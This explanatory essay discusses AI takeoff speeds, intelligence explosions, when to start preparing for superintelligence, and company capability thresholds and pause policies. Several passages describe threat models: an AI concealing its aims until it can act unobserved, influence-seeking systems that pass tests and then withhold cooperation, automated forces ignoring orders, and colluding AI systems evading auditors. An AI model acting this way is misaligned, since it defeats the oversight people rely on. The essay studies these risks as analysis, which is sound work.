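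Hanson considers a large secret lead very unlikely. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he notes that technologies rarely improve in big jumps, rarely improve abilities of every kind, and, if powerful, rarely stay secret within one project for long. An explosion in one project would require all three exceptions. The whole scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, and he puts its probability at much less than 1%. His point about secrecy is weaker than the other two because a very fast explosion would have to stay secret for only a few months.

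The prospect of a large lead could itself make companies and countries hurry. Some people describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started an explosion but each does better by starting one, whatever the others do. Conitzer reports that others reject the comparison. It fails, for example, if both sides expect an explosion to end in loss of control for everyone, because neither would gain by starting it first. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to audit each other's data centres and agree on a middle speed for AI progress, because going too fast could produce misaligned AI or social upheaval.

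Copying keeps one developer from getting too far ahead, but it also gives more developers dangerous systems. If each developer had a 2% chance per year of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be 2% with one developer and 18% with ten. More developers therefore make the world safer only if the others can contain the one that fails.

### Why a slow takeoff could still be dangerous

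A "slow" takeoff may still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now takes more than 20 years to double, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year.

A comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how much this definition allows. Suppose AI can do the same work as people, human output is 100, and AI output triples every year. Over four years, AI output rises from about 1 to 100, so total output goes from 101 to 200, and a little growth in human output makes that a full doubling. In the fifth year, AI output rises to 300 and total output doubles again to 400. The takeoff counts as slow, although AI output has grown 243-fold in five years. The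 writer, apparently Christiano, raised an initial 30% probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%.

A takeoff can also be continuous, with no sudden jumps, and still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski safely. Tom Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

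Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that version will have almost as large an effect. Incredibly powerful AI would therefore arrive after very powerful AI had already transformed the world. Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion. He accepted that there will be precursors but denied that they must have similar effects. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the brain structures that humans have but nothing like a tenth of our impact on the world.

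Yudkowsky's point about concealment matters most for learning from weaker systems. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because people might catch it. Once it could hide everything, it could act. Its behaviour would then change without warning, even though its ability had grown smoothly. Yudkowsky also doubts that people respond well to dangers that do give warning. He complained that COVID-19 came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

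By 2026, events had supported Christiano on one point, that people would have weaker systems to learn from. AI systems well short of superintelligence were doing much of the work at AI companies, and some had misbehaved in public. This does not refute Yudkowsky, since an AI that successfully concealed its aims would not appear in any list of incidents.

Christiano does not think a slow takeoff would be safe. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways in which people could lose control without one system suddenly taking over. In one, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure at the expense of what people really want. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People could correct the measures for a while, but eventually the whole system would become too complicated for them to understand.

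The other danger is that training produces systems that seek influence. They would do well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour might then favour systems that only appear to behave well. Such systems would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover if the systems failed, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, and then stop cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order. Christiano says that fast progress makes these problems worse, but adds, "I'm scared even if we have several years."

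People might be unable to reverse their mistakes even if AI progressed gradually over years. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from going back. Gradual disempowerment, discussed earlier, leads to a similar dependence even if no system seeks influence.

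Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) treats the speed of AI development as one of four factors that affect whether people keep control. The others are how well people understand what goes on inside the systems, how tightly they restrict the systems' use, and how well governments and companies coordinate. A slow takeoff gives people more time to improve these three, but does not remove the need to do so.

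Christiano's scenarios depend on people failing to tell trustworthy systems from those that only seem trustworthy. If researchers learn to tell them apart, slow progress is a great advantage, because they can apply what they learn to the next system before it becomes too powerful. Otherwise, extra years of observation will not help much. Christiano admits he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence.

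### Correction and balance among many systems

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, argues that the main reason for society to worry about AI getting out of control is a local explosion, which he calls "foom", in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Fast progress across the whole world would not be enough. The team would have to become better than everyone else combined at innovation or at stealing resources, while the others were using AI too.

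Without an intelligence explosion, Hanson expects people to control AI as they already control organisations. Companies and governments are more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter, but none has destroyed the world. Outsiders rarely need to know how a company controls its staff, because they rely on law, competition, social norms and politics to punish it if it causes harm. A misbehaving AI would likewise face lawsuits, lost customers and opposition from other powerful systems.

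*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that people's success in controlling groups of humans is very little evidence that they could control an AI far more intelligent than any human. Hanson would presumably answer that other AI systems can do the policing, but those systems would have to support the law. If the police, the courts and the companies all used AI with the same fault, competition among companies would not correct it.

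Hanson also accepts that people might slowly lose control. Each generation gives up control of the world to the next, and he does not think it is obviously worth stopping AI from succeeding humanity in the same way. Others would call that outcome a catastrophe. He and Christiano therefore disagree partly about whether a gradual transfer of power would be bad, and evidence about the speed of takeoff could not settle that question.

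*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives another reason why fast progress need not be dangerous. In Drexler's account, AI would improve AI, possibly very fast, through many specialised systems doing research rather than one agent rewriting itself. AI would reach superintelligent levels as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design. People could set each system a limited task and use some systems to check others. Drexler thinks human oversight need not slow the improvement. If he is right, even an explosion would not necessarily produce a single system capable of taking over.

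The systems could still collude, but Drexler argues that collusion is fragile. According to his post *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, it becomes harder as the systems become more diverse and have more adversarial roles, such as auditors and competitors. A single participant could expose a plot by reporting it, but copies of one model might all react alike and keep quiet.

AI has developed less like a collection of separate services than Drexler imagined. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* observes that there were three big laboratories with three big models instead of a modular world, and that every instance of ChatGPT was a copy of the others. Developers can still give copies different tasks, information and incentives, so some of Drexler's checks remain possible. But they can't assume that many systems will be diverse enough to make collusion difficult. Drexler himself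 says that AI services would bring ample risks, including their use to build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm.

### What remains without an explosion

If AI stopped improving below the human level, most versions of the risk argument would fail, though Kasirzadeh's argument about the accumulation of smaller harms would not. But AI could also keep improving at about its present pace without an explosion, and the gap between human and machine intelligence could still become very large.

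In that case, the argument fails only in the version Hanson calls foom, in which a small project overpowers the rest of the world before anyone can respond. Bostrom's scenario of a single dominant system becomes harder to defend, but a country or a very large company could still gain a decisive lead over several years if it kept its discoveries secret and others could not copy its models.

Without an intelligence explosion, the argument that people have only one chance to align superintelligence is weaker. Developers could release imperfect systems, watch them fail and correct the next ones. But they would still have to deal with the first system capable of taking over, and the good behaviour of earlier systems would be limited evidence of how it would behave, because none of them had the opportunity to take over. The danger of AI systems producing corrupted successors is also smaller, but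 it remains for as long as AI does the research.

None of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument includes an explosion, so the argument can keep them all without one, although the extra time might make some of them less likely to be true. Karnofsky's argument is also largely unaffected, because the first few hundred million copies of an AI system would run on the computers used to train it, however slowly its successors improved. The number of copies might grow more slowly after that.

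Gradual disempowerment can happen without an intelligence explosion, and slower progress could make it a larger share of the danger. In the scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people have already put AI to work throughout the economy, which is less likely the faster takeoff happens. In a very fast takeoff, people might lose control to a system that had never left the laboratory. A slow takeoff would give people years to repair the faults they found, but during that time they could also become dependent on systems whose faults they had missed.

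## Whether concern should wait until machines come close

Years of warning help only if people use them to prepare, but some prominent AI researchers have argued that it is too early to start. In their view, machines are still so far behind people that worrying about superintelligence achieves nothing and distracts from more urgent problems.

### Mars and the house cat

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain and was working at the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub carried in February of that year, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people may have settled Mars in a few hundred years and may be dying from pollution there, but nobody can do anything useful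 about it now. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He also argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, since translation programs had read far more Chinese and English than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people.

In April 2017 Yann LeCun thought machines were decades away from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). In February 2023, in a post quoted in *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before it reached ours, and that "we are nowhere near that". In May 2024 he said that researchers should have at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than people. His reasons, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats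 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, were that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and that the leading AI systems had none of these.

Ng's observation about learning still holds in 2026, since language models need far more text than people do. But it was a poor guide to how far away capable machines were, because Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code less than 12 years after the interview.

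AI did not develop in the order LeCun expected either. It overtook professional mathematicians on some famous problems without first learning to understand the physical world as a cat does. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI still lacks that understanding and that, except in mathematics and software development, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people already have (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news report). Those exceptions matter because much of AI research consists of mathematics and software. If AI can improve itself mainly through that work, we can infer little about how close an intelligence explosion is from how far AI falls short of a cat's abilities.

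### What early concern can cost

Worrying too early could mean neglecting harms that are already happening. Ng argued that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning interviewed by Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, considers superintelligence a science-fiction term. He doesn't object to people discussing it occasionally, but thinks it does great harm to technological development and to young people when it dominates public debate.

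Early action can also produce the wrong remedies. Suppose a government had tried in 2015 to regulate the AI most likely to become dangerous. It might well have chosen programs that learned to play games by trial and error, which were among the most impressive systems of the time, and ignored language models. Companies would have spent money complying with rules that did little to make today's systems safer, and lawmakers might have thought they had dealt with the problem.

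How serious these drawbacks are depends on what people do about their concern. A few dozen researchers studying AI safety hardly prevent a government from helping people who lose their jobs, while a ban on large models would affect a whole industry. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion from 2015, reports that LeCun wanted people to talk about the risk but not act on it yet. Someone could also support research now and oppose regulation until more is known.

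### Russell's asteroid

Stuart Russell answered Ng in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would begin an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how long the work would take.

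Russell also objected that Ng's comparison makes the danger sound absurd, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. Companies are, however, spending huge sums on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Overpopulation also develops slowly, and anyone can measure it by counting people. Waiting would be much safer if dangerous AI developed as slowly and visibly.

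The asteroid comparison also has a weakness. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its mass, so engineers know roughly what they have to deflect. Russell wants AI researchers to rebuild the foundations of their field so that machines no longer pursue fixed objectives. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson replies that Russell has not come close to justifying this huge demand, since we are far from knowing even roughly how AI systems in the distant future will work.

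Hanson's objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Researchers who studied GPT-2 then would have learned something useful about today's leading systems, which developed from similar language models, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time. In 2026, researchers can study systems that already do much of the work of building their successors.

### Why no agreed alarm may sound

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign that human-level AI is near would ever be clear enough for everyone to agree on. This is an objection to accepting Russell's point but waiting for clear signs before starting work.

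His comparison comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that leaving is acceptable. He expected signs of approaching AGI to be like smoke, which people can always explain away.

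Even the people who build a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These are selected examples, and Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was that far away. He argues that the experts would have felt much the same in both cases, because the technology seemed far off until they knew how to build it.

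Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far away, to name the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50–60%, and a few months later a new method reached about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but the gap had narrowed much faster than one would expect given the researchers' confidence about the coming decades.

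Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that within 121 years machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Others, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave 44 years. He took this as a sign that the researchers were not really estimating anything. A reader suggested instead that the first group may have given a later date for all occupations to be consistent with the dates they had just given for several particular ones. In either case, small changes in the questions moved the answer by decades.

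*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as alarms, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has achieved them all without any general agreement that AGI was imminent. By September 2026, people could express alarm about AI without looking foolish, but they still disagreed about whether it was justified. That month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI might kill everyone by 2030. Ng called such fears "much more science fiction than science", and President Trump called concerns about AI a hoax, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*.

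Yudkowsky's essay gives a good reason not to wait for agreement, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence of danger. Another reader of the essay pointed out that the space industry has no alarm for an alien invasion either. People still need other reasons to think that the danger is real and that preparing for it now would help.

### Counting the lead time

Whether there is time to wait is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and the dangerous level is three years of ordinary progress away. If people start now, they have a year to spare. If AI progress becomes ten times faster, the dangerous level is only 3.6 months away and the safeguard will be more than 20 months late. In general,

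$$\text{time to spare} = \frac{D}{s} - T$$

Here $D$ is the distance to the dangerous level, measured in years of ordinary progress, $s$ is the speed of AI progress as a multiple of its ordinary rate, and $T$ is the time needed to build the safeguard. The table uses the same three years of progress and two-year safeguard.

| Pace of AI progress | Time until the dangerous level | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
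| Ordinary throughout | 36 months | 12 months |
| Twice as fast throughout | 18 months | −6 months |
| Ordinary for two years, then ten times as fast | 25.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Ten times as fast throughout | 3.6 months | −20.4 months |

In the third row, people who started the two years of work at once would finish just in time, while those who waited for progress to speed up would have about five weeks to do it.

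AI might also help build the safeguard. If AI progress ran at ten times its ordinary pace throughout, AI would have to make work on the safeguard nearly seven times faster for it to be ready on time. Some safeguards, such as an international treaty, would be hard to speed up that much.

How early people should start preparing therefore depends on how fast machines will improve. If preparation takes two years and progress continues at its ordinary pace, people can start when the dangerous level is two years away. If progress will be ten times faster, they have to start when that level would still be 20 years away at the ordinary pace, and machines may not look at all threatening then. People may therefore disagree about when to start even if they agree completely about what machines can do today.

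Nobody knows the real value of $D$ or $s$, so the decision also depends on probabilities and costs. Starting the two-year safeguard now, instead of a year from now, is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times S > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the dangerous level arrives between two and three years from now. A safeguard started today would be ready by then, but one started next year would not. $q$ is the chance that work begun now proves useful, $S$ is the loss the safeguard would prevent, and $c$ is the extra cost of starting now.

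Suppose that $S$ is $5 trillion, $q$ is 40% and $c$ is $10 billion (all invented figures). Starting now is then worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.5%. Someone who thought the danger equally likely to arrive in any of the next 300 years would put $p$ at about 0.3%, slightly below that threshold, and would wait. If the measure cost $1 trillion, as a long halt to the industry might, $p$ would have to be above 50%. A value of $p$ between 0.5% and 50% would therefore justify $10 billion of research but not a $1 trillion halt.

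Waiting can raise $q$, because researchers will know more about the dangerous systems as those systems get nearer. This is the best argument for delay, and it applies most to measures that depend on technical details. It applies less to secure data centres and a way to report incidents, which would probably be useful whatever the systems turn out to be like.

### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

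Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. If so, one could choose a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI beforehand and prepare people to act when it happens. AI companies have done something like this with capability thresholds, levels of ability that they name in advance as triggers for action. The table compares their thresholds for AI that does AI research. Its entries come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

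| Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress | Research into stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, tests of the models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
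| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review, including before large-scale internal use |
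| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same review and still stronger security |

Some of these thresholds compare AI with the company's staff, and others measure how fast AI is progressing. A threshold based on speed may leave little time to respond. At five times the ordinary pace, three years of progress take about seven months. A company that waited until OpenAI's "Critical" level to start work on a safeguard that takes two years to build would therefore finish far too late, unless it also stopped development. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at that point, but it lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

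Anthropic defines the doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, an earlier wording could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, a reading the company ruled out in April 2026. Estimates of how much faster staff must work to double overall progress range from 3.5 to about 40 times, so doubling their productivity would be a much lower threshold.

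Even when a threshold is defined exactly in advance, it can be hard to tell whether AI has crossed it, and people still argue about it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required subjective judgements. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, so the rate may or may not have doubled. METR also used a different comparison period from the one in Anthropic's policy.

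### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow its recommendations for the industry only in some cases where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

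Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. The earlier example of ten developers, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing control of its AI, partly supports this. If one stops, the chance of at least one failure that year falls only from 18% to 17%.

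The benefit of pausing would be greater if the company had the most capable models, or if its example persuaded others to pause. Unlike freedom to pause, a firm commitment also settles the decision before there is money at stake. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold leads to more monitoring and disclosure, but the company decides at the time whether to stop. These policies matter beyond the companies that wrote them, since GovAI notes that they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

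### Demands made in advance

Some people want limits that apply however far away the dangerous systems are. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

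A threshold lets development continue until someone shows that AI has reached a dangerous level, whereas the prohibition bars development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The ban therefore stays in place while they disagree. But authorities would need to know which projects count as developing superintelligence, and a project to build a better programming assistant might look much the same. They would probably still need thresholds to enforce the ban.

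On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If progress is speeding up, estimates of how early to start should include the time needed to negotiate such agreements, as well as the time needed to build technical safeguards.

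Agreeing on the conditions for lifting a limit is also hard. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. Conitzer thinks the members had very different outcomes in mind. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting requirements and preparations to limit the pace of progress.

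### The case against early regulation

By 2026, the leading opponents of regulating AI for existential risk relied less on the claim that capable machines were centuries away. Ng now argues mainly that safety is an engineering problem. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he compares AI with aviation. People cannot control aeroplanes perfectly, but engineers made them much safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He regards the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, as another fault to fix. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun similarly blames such incidents on badly designed test environments and calls them totally preventable. He also expects AI to improve gradually, so that no machine could suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity.

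Ng also argues that companies that have spent billions on their models would like governments to stop others from giving similar models away, and that stories about extinction help to persuade regulators. In 2023 he said that requiring licences for AI would "crush innovation", as ReadWrite's *Google Brain founder* reports, but he supported thoughtful transparency rules. His objection is a serious reason for governments to write the rules carefully, and Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The objection does not show that the danger is unreal, since a company can profit from a true warning.

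The comparison with aviation supports learning from failure, as long as the failures are visible and people can recover from them. Those conditions have held for AI incidents so far, but they would not hold for a system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky. The comparison also supports setting some rules in advance, because aviation is heavily regulated and airliners have to pass official tests before they carry passengers.

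Others think companies already have enough reason to be careful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says companies can move quickly and pause when a system is not safe, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says competition and legal liability give them enough incentive. But liability works best when a company survives to pay for the harm it causes and the victims survive to sue, and Anthropic cited competition as the reason it no longer promises to pause.
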